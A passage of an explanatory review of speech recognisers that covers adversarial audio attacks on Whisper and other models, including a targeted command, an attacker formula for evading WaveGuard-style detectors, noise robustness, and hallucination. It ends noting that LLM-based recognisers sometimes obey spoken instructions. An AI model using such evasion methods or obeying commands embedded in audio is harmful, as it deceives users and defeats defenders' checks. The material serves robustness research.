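Only the one-second delay left enough time for the computation, and at that delay the text added less than three percentage points. The audio-only version lacks both the transcript and the prediction, so comparing against it does not show how much of the gain comes from predicting upcoming words. With no delay, the real upcoming words worked worse than the language model's guesses, which would be odd if the attack's strength came from accurate prediction. Xie and colleagues conclude that the text helps even when the prediction is wrong.

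The noise also transferred poorly to Whisper. It raised the WER of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, from about 2% to as much as 19%, but Whisper-small's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. All the tests used digital files, so the attack's effect in a real room is unknown.

### How architecture and training changed the risk

Newer recognisers make fewer errors on ordinary speech, but they are not consistently harder to attack. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared seven recognisers trained on the same collection of audiobooks. Two used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes audio one step at a time. The targeted attack succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings for these two, and it needed fairly loud noise (SNRs of 14 and 23 dB). The other five used transformers, and the attack succeeded every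 time with quieter noise (32 to 40 dB).

The order reversed for untargeted attacks, which did more damage to the LSTM models. Olivier and Raj could not readily explain this. They also found encoder-decoders harder to attack than CTC systems, but suspected that the extra layers merely made the gradients less useful to the attacker. If so, a better attack would remove the advantage, so it is risky to call a model robust because one attack on it failed.

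In their study of Whisper, Olivier and Raj compared random and optimised noise on all five multilingual versions, and also tried to make them write "OK Google, browse to evil.com":

| Model | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, optimised noise at 40 dB | Targeted attack succeeds | Average SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on audiobooks | 89.1% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
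| Whisper-tiny | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82% | 37 dB |
| Whisper-base | 77.9% | 80.4% | 77% | 35 dB |
| Whisper-small | 52.0% | 61.5% | 53% | 32 dB |
| Whisper-medium | 36.5% | 38.9% | 65% | 30 dB |
| Whisper-large | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82% | 27 dB |

Larger versions of Whisper were more robust to both kinds of noise. The targeted attack needed louder noise as the models grew, but its success rate followed no clear pattern. Each rate is based on only 17 recordings, so one recording changes it by about six percentage points. The standard targeted attack was less effective on Whisper at first because the first token of the transcript was particularly hard to change. Whisper's English-only versions failed at fainter noise levels, mostly around 40 dB, so training on many languages may offer some protection.

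Multilingual training also adds a weakness, because Whisper has to identify the language before it transcribes. Olivier and Raj tailored noise at 45 dB to each recording to make Whisper-medium detect the wrong language. Its word error rate then exceeded 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data, and rose by 16 to 60 percentage points for English and Italian.

Self-supervised pretraining also affected how attacks transfer. In this method, a model learns to represent speech from recordings without transcripts, and developers then fine-tune it on a smaller transcribed set. Olivier and Raj took two wav2vec 2.0 models, which are trained this way, that started from the same pretrained encoder and tested each with noise computed on the other. Untargeted noise at 25 dB produced WERs of 80% and 84%. With targeted noise, the error rates against the attacker's sentence were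 48% and 61%, so roughly half of the sentence came through. Between models without this pretraining, those rates were 86% to 108%, so the attacker's sentence hardly appeared. Noise computed on a larger wav2vec 2.0 model also transferred partly to a smaller one with different starting weights, so shared weights can't fully explain the transfer.

They then attacked the pretrained encoder, without using any transcript, by adding noise that pushed its output vectors away from their normal values. At 20 dB, the noise gave the two models fine-tuned from that encoder WERs of 82% and 96%, while the other five stayed between 8% and 23%. A recogniser that uses a public encoder may inherit the encoder's weaknesses.

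### Defences and attackers who know about them

The early perturbations were fragile, so a defender can try to detect them by changing the audio slightly. WaveGuard, a system built by Hussain and colleagues, transcribes each recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. The transformation usually has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech, but it often disrupts a carefully computed perturbation.

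They tested five transformations. Three simple ones lowered and restored the sampling rate, rounded the waveform's values, or filtered out high and low frequencies. The other two rebuilt the speech from a compact description, either a mel spectrogram or linear predictive coding (LPC), which models the vocal tract. All five detected almost every recording altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Universal perturbations garble the transcript instead of replacing it, so they were harder to detect, with accuracies of 83% to 92%.

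Hussain and colleagues then assumed that the attacker knew about the defence. This attacker adds a second loss, so that both the recording and its transformed copy produce the chosen sentence:

minimise c‖δ‖² + c₁ × Loss(x + δ, t) + c₂ × Loss(g(x + δ), t)

Here g is the transformation.

| Transformation | Detection accuracy, unaware attacker | Detection accuracy, informed attacker | Peak of informed attack relative to speech |
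|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −33 dB |
| Rounding values | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB |
| Rebuilding from mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | −29 dB |
| Rebuilding with LPC | 100% | 86% | −29 dB |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the simple transformations offered no protection against an informed attacker. The other two, the mel spectrogram and LPC, failed only when the perturbation reached about −15 dB and −17 dB respectively. These perturbations have more than 25 times the amplitude needed against an undefended model, and people can clearly hear them.

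Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the audio before transcription to mask the perturbation. It suits models that already tolerate noise, but it reduces accuracy. When Olivier and Raj tested it on Whisper-base under untargeted attack at 35 dB, it lowered the WER from 90.3% to 35.6% but raised the WER on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%. Żelasko and colleagues combined smoothing with noisy training data on a transformer encoder-decoder. Under their targeted attack, the model still transcribed most of the attacker's sentence, with an error rate of 26% against that text.

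Żelasko and colleagues had more success with a vocoder, a neural network that generates a new waveform from a mel spectrogram. With the same recogniser, it blocked the attacker's sentence completely and reduced the WER against the spoken words from 103% to 37%. Adding noise to the training data reduced that WER to 16%, while the WER on ordinary speech rose by less than one percentage point.

The defence, a vocoder combined with noisy training data, was tested against an informed attacker only on the smaller DeepSpeech 2. The attacker computed the perturbation through both the vocoder and the recogniser. This did not make the recogniser output the chosen sentence, but it raised the word error rate (WER) against the spoken words from 37% to 98%.

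*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack that converts a recording into the vectors of a self-supervised speech encoder, alters them and uses a vocoder to turn them back into speech. The alterations are chosen to make the correct transcript improbable for Whisper-small, with a penalty on abrupt changes between successive vectors and on excess high-frequency sound. The changes are part of the newly generated speech, so there is no separate layer of noise for a defence to remove.

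The new attack raised the WER of an undefended Whisper-small from 4.8% to 75.4%. A strong attack on the waveform raised it to 78.8%, and a sound that silences Whisper raised it to 99.5%. Liao and colleagues found that the new attack was more effective than the other two against versions of Whisper-small that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers include attacked recordings in the training data. Across four kinds of such training, the new attack still caused WERs of 67% to 71%, compared with 30% to 39% for the waveform attack and about 6% for the silencing sound.

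The vocoder alone does not explain the errors, because the WER was only 6.6% when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that attacks the recogniser. Ten volunteers could still understand the altered speech, transcribing it with a WER of 5.5%, and they judged 86% of the pairs of original and altered clips indistinguishable.

The attack also transferred well to other recognisers. Liao and colleagues created the recordings using only Whisper-small, but the same recordings gave Whisper-large a WER of 53% and two CTC recognisers about 40%. In a small test with 100 sentences from three speakers, they played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it on smartphones. The WER was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

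The evidence against WaveGuard is weaker. With its transformation in place, the new attack caused a WER of 57.0%, barely more than the 55.4% of the strong waveform attack. Liao and colleagues also scored WaveGuard by the errors left in the transcript, although it is designed to flag a recording when two transcripts disagree. A recording can produce a bad transcript and still be flagged, so the test does not show how many of the altered recordings WaveGuard would have caught.

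## How LLM decoders cope with noise, gaps and accents

The language prior matters most when the audio is unclear. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows why. For two candidate sentences a and b and audio X:

P(a | X) / P(b | X) = [P(X | a) / P(X | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence from the sounds, and the second is the prior.

Suppose the decoder's prior favours "dinner is at eight" over "dinner is at Nate's" by 20 to 1, and the speaker says "Nate's". On a clear recording, the sounds might favour "Nate's" by 1,000 to 1. The prior reduces this to 50 to 1, so the transcript is still right. In a noisy kitchen, the sounds might favour "Nate's" by only 5 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 1 for "eight", so the recogniser writes a fluent but wrong sentence.

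The same prior, 20 to 1 for "eight", helps if the speaker did say "eight". Noisy audio that favours "eight" by 5 to 1 gives combined odds of 100 to 1. Even if noise makes the audio favour "Nate's" by 5 to 1, the recogniser still writes "eight".

A prior can lower the average error rate while making recognition of rare phrases worse. Suppose people say "eight" 20 times as often as "Nate's", and the noisy audio points to the right phrase five times in six. Without a prior, the recogniser is wrong about 17% of the time. With the prior, it always writes "eight", so it gets every "Nate's" wrong, but its overall error rate falls to one in 21, or about 5%.

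### Rare words

A word can be rare in transcribed speech but common in text. A drug's name, for example, may hardly occur in a recogniser's training transcripts but appear in thousands of documents. A large language model may then give the name a higher prior probability than a conventional decoder would.

Wang (2025), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Rare Word Recognition Improvements Through LLM Integration*, joined the encoder of Whisper v2 to Qwen-7B-Chat, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trained the system on 190,000 hours of audio, mostly from YouTube. Wang compared it with a version of Whisper v2 that was fine-tuned under similar conditions but kept its original decoder. On mock medical consultations, both systems had a word error rate (WER) of 7.7%. On the harder of two hand-picked lists of rare words from those consultations, the language model reduced the error rate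 from 35.6% to 32.2%. On a mixture of broadcasts, calls and meetings, it reduced the rare-word error rate from 18.0% to 17.0%, while the overall WER was 9.2% with the original decoder and 9.3% with the language model.

Wang also trained a transducer from scratch, which did much worse on the harder list (40.2%) but better on the consultations overall (6.7%). Wang concludes that the speech encoder mostly determines overall accuracy and that the language model helps with rare words. The experiment did not vary the noise level, but the odds example suggests that this help could shrink as the audio gets worse, because even a raised prior for a drug name is usually lower than the prior for an everyday word that sounds similar.

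### Noise and echo

Ginjala and colleagues ran the broadest test of damaged audio across the three levels of language modelling. They compared nine recognisers: wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model, three sizes of Whisper, and five LLM-based systems (two sizes of Qwen3-ASR, two of Granite-Speech, and Canary-Qwen). The recordings came from Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, and Fair-Speech, in which speakers in the United States all read the same prompts.

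They damaged each recording in four ways, at three levels of severity:

- background noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 10 and 0 dB
- reverberation, with echoes that took 0.3, 0.6 or 1 second to die away
- a stretch of silence, inserted at a random point and equal to 25%, 50% or 75% of the recording's length
- masking, which replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the audio with zeros, in several separate pieces

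Nine models, 12 conditions and two datasets made 216 runs.

On Fair-Speech, noise at 0 dB raised the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B from 4.7% to 7.4% and that of Whisper-large-v3 from 7.8% to 12.1%. Both error rates rose by about 55%, so Qwen3-ASR was more accurate in noise only because it was more accurate to begin with. Ginjala and colleagues instead take the results as a sign that stronger language priors compensate better for noise.

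Reverberation did little harm to either. With the longest echo, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 5.0% and Whisper-large-v3 had 8.4%. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), a benchmark that pairs clean audiobook recordings with echoing copies, found larger effects in five sizes of Whisper. The echo added 2.3 percentage points for Whisper-large-v3 and 15.5 for the smallest model, which was the most affected. Model size and the choice of simulated rooms can evidently matter a great deal even with the same type of decoder.

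### Missing audio

Masking was by far the most damaging condition. These are the results on Fair-Speech with 30% of the audio erased:

| Model | Language model | WER, intact audio | WER, 30% masked | Inserted words | Share of insertions from loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | Implicit | 11.5% | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Implicit | 7.8% | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | LLM | 8.0% | 38.4% | 10,187 | About half |
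| Granite-Speech 2B | LLM | 9.0% | 43.4% | 7,689 | About half |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | LLM | 6.6% | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM | 4.7% | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

Whisper-large-v3's word error rate was about three percentage points higher than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's on both intact and masked recordings. In relative terms, however, the gap shrank from 65% on intact recordings to 9% on masked ones.

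The language model seems to have restored few of the missing words. With a usual WER of 4.7%, a recogniser that left out every erased word and made its usual errors on the rest would score about 33%, close to the 33.9% that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B scored. This estimate is approximate because some gaps fall in pauses and others cut words in half.

In masking tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B produced 38 times fewer insertions than Whisper-small, the weakest Whisper model in the study, and about eight times fewer than Whisper-large-v3. They emphasise the 38-fold difference and present it as a result for LLM-based decoders, but Granite-Speech 8B, which is also LLM-based, inserted almost as many words as Whisper-large-v3.

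The decoding settings also affected these counts. Ginjala and colleagues capped Whisper's output at 440 tokens per recording and the LLM-based systems' output at 256, so a loop in Whisper could run 1.7 times as long. They also used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Without the penalty on repeated tokens that Saon and colleagues had used, Granite-Speech probably looped more than it would in normal use.

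Qwen3-ASR may have filled the gaps with invented words despite its low insertion count, because invented words that replace erased ones count as substitutions. The loops seem to come from decoders that write one token at a time, since wav2vec 2.0 does not decode this way and fewer than 2% of its inserted words were repetitions.

Memorisation may also have helped the LLM-based systems on Common Voice, because many of its sentences come from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text for large language models. Ginjala and colleagues argue that memorisation cannot explain these systems' lead, since the lead persists when masking has removed the words. This argument is weak, because a model that had memorised a sentence could supply its missing words. Under 30% masking, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's lead over the best Whisper model grew from 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points on Common Voice but did not grow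 on Fair-Speech. Memorisation could explain that difference, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

### Silence

Inserting silence leaves every spoken word intact, so any extra errors come from how the recogniser handles the pause. WER hardly changed for Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence for Whisper and Granite-Speech. Repetition accounted for 57–60% of Whisper-small's insertion errors, 31–43% of Granite-Speech's and under 4% of Qwen3-ASR's.

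Using a large language model therefore neither causes nor prevents this problem. Qwen3-ASR's good results are more likely due to its training, since its developers taught it to return an empty transcript when nobody speaks.

Silence also harmed recognition of some accents much more than others. With 75% silence, Whisper-large-v3's WER on speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, almost entirely because of inserted words. On Indian-accented speech, WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% because the pause interrupted some of the loops that Whisper produced on the original recordings. With Whisper-small, 25% silence more than quadrupled the WER for African accents and barely changed it for Canadian ones, but there were only 51 recordings with African accents.

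### Accents

On undamaged recordings from Common Voice, the strong language prior of LLM-based systems did not appear to harm recognition of unfamiliar accents. Such harm was possible even without noise, because an unfamiliar pronunciation gives the recogniser weaker evidence for the right word. On Indian-accented speech, the LLM-based systems had WERs from 7.2% (Canary-Qwen) to 12.9% (Granite-Speech 8B), compared with 13.2% for Whisper-medium and 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0.

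Whisper-large-v3's 19.0% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 9.5% to 43.5%, because a few runaway transcripts contributed so many words. The data therefore cannot establish that the model is worse than Whisper-medium on this accent.

Noise brought back some of the expected disadvantage. At 10 dB, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 8.0% to 11.5% for African accents. It rose from 5.8% to 7.4% for US accents, stayed at 4.4% for Australian accents and fell slightly for Canadian accents. The odds example would predict this pattern if accented speech starts with less acoustic evidence to spare, though Ginjala and colleagues did not test that explanation directly.

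On Fair-Speech, all nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest WER for this group, 8.5%, compared with 10.2% for Whisper-large-v3. But its WER for White speakers was 2.8%, compared with Whisper's 9.4%, so the gap between the two groups was much wider. Because the ratio of error rates between groups can get worse even when every group gets better transcripts, both the ratio and the error rates are worth reporting.

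### Compression or training data?

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that the design of the audio encoder matters more than the size of the language model. The two Granite-Speech models, which share an encoder, offer some support because the larger one was not reliably more robust. The 8B model had a lower WER than the 2B model under masking, but it inserted more words and its results varied more between accents.

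They also argue that heavy audio compression makes a recogniser less robust. They class Qwen3-ASR's compression as low, Canary-Qwen's as medium and Granite-Speech's as high. WER under masking, the share of loops and the gap between accents all increased in that order when they compared the models of about two billion parameters. The published specifications, however, do not match these labels very well:

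| System | Compression, as Ginjala and colleagues class it | Vectors per second | Hours of training audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | Low | 12.5 | About 40 million, for the encoder |
| Canary-Qwen | Medium | 12.5 | 234,000 |
| Granite-Speech | High | 10 | About 60,000 |

Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen pass the same number of vectors per second to the language model, so the compression rate cannot explain the difference between them. Granite-Speech passes only a fifth fewer. Its Q-former might lose information in some other way, but the type of connector made little difference to accuracy in Saon and colleagues' tests.

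The models rank in the same order by amount of training audio as they do by robustness. Qwen3-ASR's encoder was trained on more than 600 times as much audio as Granite-Speech, although another recogniser produced the transcripts for Qwen3-ASR's audio. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* also says that a final stage of reinforcement learning, on about 50,000 recordings, played an essential role in the model's tolerance of noise.

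Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the decoder's effect from that of the training data. The amount of training data alone does not fully explain the results, since Whisper-small learned from over ten times as much audio as Granite-Speech but looped far more. Settling the question would require training several recognisers on the same data and varying only the compression.

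### One encoder, two decoders

NVIDIA has published noise tests for two closely related models that come nearer to a controlled comparison. The model card *canary-1b-flash* describes a conventional encoder-decoder that learned from 85,000 hours of speech in four languages. According to *canary-qwen-2.5b*, the card for Canary-Qwen, NVIDIA built the newer system from that model and a large language model, then trained it on 234,000 hours of English. NVIDIA added white noise to the same audiobook recordings for both:

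| Model | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1b-flash, no LLM | 2.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% | 29.7% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B, LLM | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 30.6% |

The version with the large language model did slightly worse at every level, despite being trained on more English data. Its error rate was also slightly higher on clean audiobooks (1.6% against 1.5%), but it was lower on corporate earnings calls (10.4% against 12.8%) and meetings (10.2% against 13.1%). The language model may not be the reason for the better result on meetings, however, because about 15% of the training data for this version came from the same collection of meetings as the test set.

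On recordings of music, noise and other sounds, Canary-Qwen output 138 characters per minute, compared with 61 for its predecessor. The two models differ in more than the decoder, but the comparison provides no evidence that a large language model makes a recogniser more tolerant of steady noise.

### When only the connector is trained

LLM-based recognisers can also be much more fragile than conventional ones. SLAM-ASR is a simple design in which developers freeze the speech encoder and the language model and train only a small connector. *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues, 2025) compared a version that used Vicuna-7B as its language model with a CTC recogniser built on the same encoder, WavLM-large.

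| Training data | Test data | WER, CTC | WER, SLAM-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | Audiobooks | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Audiobooks | Common Voice | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Audiobooks | Contact-centre calls | 31.8% | 69.7% |
| Audiobooks | Private phone calls | 38.5% | Over 100% |
| Contact-centre calls | Contact-centre calls | 17.0% | 13.8% |
| Contact-centre calls | Audiobooks | 17.1% | 60.4% |

SLAM-ASR matched or beat the CTC system when the test recordings resembled the two training sets. On unfamiliar recordings it was far worse, and its error rate sometimes exceeded 100%, mainly because it produced long runs of invented words.

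Smaller changes to the audio also made SLAM-ASR less accurate. Babble, a mixture of many voices, degraded its performance substantially even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, but left the CTC system almost unaffected. When Kumar and colleagues slowed audiobook recordings to half speed, SLAM-ASR's WER rose from 2.6% to nearly 12%, and errors increased in recordings that now lasted longer than about 30 seconds. The CTC system handled slow speech well. Both systems got worse at a similar rate when speech was faster than normal.

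Kumar and colleagues suspected that the connector had learned shortcuts specific to its training recordings. To check, they matched each of its output vectors to the nearest word piece in the language model's vocabulary and got mostly gibberish. When they also trained the language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the matched pieces looked much more like the spoken words. With LoRA, the WER of the system trained on contact-centre calls fell from 13.8% to 11.6% on similar calls and from 60.4% to 22.5% on audiobooks.

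Most of the fragility therefore came from how the parts were joined, although 22.5% is still worse than the CTC system's 17.1%. The large commercial and open LLM-based recognisers are trained well beyond the connector and on far more speech, which probably explains why SLAM-ASR's failures do not appear in the tests of Qwen3-ASR.

### Other noise benchmarks

*SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark for spoken search queries, includes several other LLM-based recognisers. Its developers generated 37,317 queries with synthetic voices and mixed in noise from places such as buses, cafés and kitchens. The table compares clean speech with speech at 0 dB, using word error rate for English and character error rate for Chinese:

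| Model | Type | English, clean | English, 0 dB | Chinese, clean | Chinese, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | Conventional | 3.3% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| SenseVoice-Small | Conventional | 8.8% | 13.3% | 5.3% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | LLM-based | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| Fun-ASR-Nano | LLM-based | 6.5% | 10.0% | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| GLM-ASR-Nano | LLM-based | 6.6% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 11.4% |

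The type of decoder does not predict which systems cope best with noise. In English, Whisper-large-v3 had the lowest error rate on clean speech but fell behind Qwen3-ASR at 0 dB. Its clean score may overstate its accuracy, because the developers used Whisper-large-v3 to help find faulty recordings. The English error rate of SenseVoice-Small, which has no large language model, rose by about half, much like those of Qwen3-ASR and Fun-ASR-Nano. In Chinese, GLM-ASR-Nano's error rate more than doubled, a larger proportional rise than either conventional model's.

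Alibaba's own tests of Mandarin in extreme noise also show a wide range among LLM-based systems. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a character error rate of 16.2% and Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano had 36.6%, while Whisper-large-v3 had 63.2%. Whisper's error rate was already more than double Qwen3-ASR's in ordinary Mandarin conversation (14.0% against 6.5%), so noise accounts for only part of the gap between those two.

Ginjala and colleagues applied one kind of damage at a time, but real recordings often combine several. *Back to Basics* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, covers conditions their study left out, including telephone compression, distant microphones and clipping (distortion that occurs when a sound is too loud for the recording equipment).

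Noise can also change which system is best for a task that uses speech but does not need a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that process audio directly with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model answers from the transcript. On one task, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, Google's Gemini scored 90.4% on clean audio, two percentage points ahead of a Whisper pipeline. With babble at 0 dB, Gemini fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points behind the pipeline, which lost only 2.6 points.

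## When the language model overrides the audio

A recogniser that writes one token at a time predicts each token partly from the ones it has already written, so an early error changes the prior for everything after it. When Whisper turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens", the first error was small, since "grow" and "go" sound alike. But after "go and see", "what happens" is a much more common continuation than "monkeys".

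Suppose the sounds favour "monkeys", the right word, over "what" by 50 to 1. After "grow sea", the language model's prior might favour "monkeys" by 10 to 1, making the combined odds 500 to 1 for "monkeys". After "go and see", the prior might favour "what" by 1,000 to 1, making the combined odds 20 to 1 for "what", even though the audio is just as clear. Each further word of the false sentence makes the next false word more likely. The transcript has lost its acoustic grounding, meaning that the audio no longer determines what the decoder writes.

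*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) illustrates this in Voxtral-3B, a small audio-language model, by plotting how one of its attention heads, the components that weight different parts of the input, distributed its weight over the recording. The weight moved steadily from the beginning of the audio to the end during a correct transcription, but returned to the opening moments during a hallucination, so the position in the audio no longer matched the position in the text.

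Even correct words can depend only weakly on their own sounds. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, replaced the stretch of audio containing a word with silence and measured how far the word's probability fell:

contribution = average over the word's tokens of [log p(token | earlier words, intact audio) − log p(token | earlier words, edited audio)]

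The earlier words were always the correct ones, so only the audio differed. Sailor and colleagues called the dependence weak if the intact audio no more than doubled the probability, averaged over the word's tokens. These are their averages over talks, meetings and audiobooks:

| Model | Type | Correct words that depend weakly on their own audio | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | General audio-language model | 33.1% | 6.5% |
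| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | LLM-based | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Conventional | 36.4% | 9.8% |
| Voxtral Small | General audio-language model | 37.5% | 9.1% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | LLM-based | 43.7% | 5.2% |
| MERaLiON-3-ASR | LLM-based | 48.7% | 8.1% |

Whisper ranks in the middle for grounding, so a decoder pretrained on text does not necessarily weaken it. A low word error rate (WER) does not guarantee strong grounding either. Granite Speech had the lowest WER but the second-highest share of weakly grounded words, and the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.03 across all 18 pairs of model and dataset.

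Weak dependence on the audio is often harmless. When the models transcribed the edited audio freely, they still wrote 76–83% of the fifth of words that depended least on the audio, and about 1% of the fifth that depended most. They may have recovered some of these words from neighbouring sounds, because the encoder mixes information across positions. But a decoder that can supply an expected word without its audio may also wrongly supply it when the speaker said something else.

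### Why fluent errors go unnoticed

Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, disabled the last block of layers in a CTC recogniser's encoder, and one resulting transcript was obviously wrong: "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter". An intact transducer in the same study transcribed "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" as "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". This output is odd but grammatical, and a reader without the recording could not tell that the speaker was talking about birds.

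Automatic checks have the same difficulty. For the HALAS dataset, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from corporate earnings calls and mark every passage in seven recognisers' transcripts that had no phonetic counterpart in the audio. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, scored no better than 0.62 as a detector of invented text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

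Comparing the output with a correct transcript helped only somewhat in detecting hallucinations. Some hallucinated transcripts had a WER of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. GPT-4o mini, given the correct transcript of each clip, found 63% of Whisper-large-v3's hallucinations, but 70% of the transcripts it flagged were not hallucinations. A classifier that used Whisper's internal vectors and no reference transcript found 59%, and 46% of the transcripts it flagged were not hallucinations.

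### Hallucination in conventional recognisers

All seven recognisers in HALAS were conventional, and all hallucinated. The rates ran from 21.4% of clips for a fine-tuned Whisper to 43.8% for Whisper-large-v2, with 33.7% for Parakeet, a transducer-type model. These rates are far above normal because HALAS uses the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most. Many of the hallucinations were short, and on average a model's ten most common phrases, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its total.

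Whisper had already drawn attention for inventing longer passages of text. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues submitted 13,140 segments of recorded interviews to OpenAI's service in spring 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed the recordings twice and looked for passages that differed. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%.

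Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinations harmful because they described violence, invented facts about people, or imitated an authority such as a broadcaster. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Hallucinations were more common for people whose recordings had longer stretches without speech, as is typical of aphasia. An average error rate would hide these hallucinations, since the rest of the transcript was often highly accurate.

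In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal sounds, machine sounds and plain noise. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the outputs. Subtitle credits also appeared, which suggests that Whisper learned such phrases from the online videos in its training data.

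The length of the recording also affected Whisper's output. In a smaller test with 200 sounds, Whisper produced text for 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. It often produced different text for the same sound cut to a different length, so the text is poor evidence of what the sound resembled.

Simple precautions reduce this problem considerably. When the researchers placed sounds before or after clear speech, Whisper's WER was 104.8%. A voice activity detector, which removes stretches without speech, lowered it to 8.0%. Also deleting repeated passages and known false phrases lowered it to 6.5%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shifts the vectors inside Whisper's encoder away from patterns associated with hallucination.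 With this method, Whisper-large-v3 produced text for 27.3% of the paper's non-speech recordings, down from 86.9%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

LLM-based recognisers also produce text when given noise. On a test set in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech unrelated to OpenAI's Whisper model, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio did for 35.5%. The rate was 4.5% for a system trained to estimate how uncertain the signal was. Training Qwen3-ASR to return an empty transcript evidently did not fully prevent the problem. Whisper was tested on different recordings, so these rates do not show which kind of recogniser is worse.

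General models have an extra difficulty because users may ask about speech that isn't in the recording. The benchmark *HalluAudio* (2026) pairs a recording that has no intelligible speech with a question about what the speaker says. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered with a sentence about a film, GPT-4o-Audio with one about tuition costs, and MiMo-Audio with "Thank you for watching!". Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly reported white noise.

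### CTC and transducer systems

Whisper's decoder resembles a language model, so its invented text is not very surprising. Sayed and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two recognisers with much weaker language modelling, a CTC system and a transducer. They ran both on 10,058 recordings, including some with echo, clipping, telephone compression, gaps or foreign accents.

A simple rule flagged 185 CTC transcripts and 116 transducer transcripts, mostly because they shared no sequence of four words with the reference. A language model judged only one of the flagged CTC transcripts and eight of the flagged transducer transcripts to be fluent and substantially off-topic. Among unflagged transcripts, it found two more in a sample of 700 from the transducer and none in a sample of 700 from the CTC system. Extrapolating from these samples gives roughly 36 fluent fabrications for the transducer,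 or 0.4% of the recordings. The difference is consistent with the transducer's partial memory for text, but the counts are tiny and the two systems were trained on different data.

The researchers then skipped one encoder block at a time. Skipping a middle block had little effect, but skipping the last one ruined nearly every CTC transcript and most of the transducer's. The CTC system produced garbled fragments, and the transducer produced repetitive loops. Across all their interventions, including some on the transducer's prediction network, the judge found no fluent fabrication in 354 sampled transcripts. Sayed and colleagues conclude that losing grounding in the audio is necessary for a hallucination but not sufficient. The decoder must also be able to produce a plausible sentence without guidance from the audio. Large language models are very good at this, but the experiments did not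 include one, so their role in hallucination is an inference.

### Four failures of LLM-based recognisers

Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe four ways in which knowledge of language or of other tasks displaces transcription:

- **Unwanted translation or transliteration.** The speaker mixes Mandarin and English, and the model converts a meaningful part of the sentence into the other language or script.
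- **Obeying an instruction.** The speaker says "please translate", or the text prompt contains a conflicting command, and the model carries it out.
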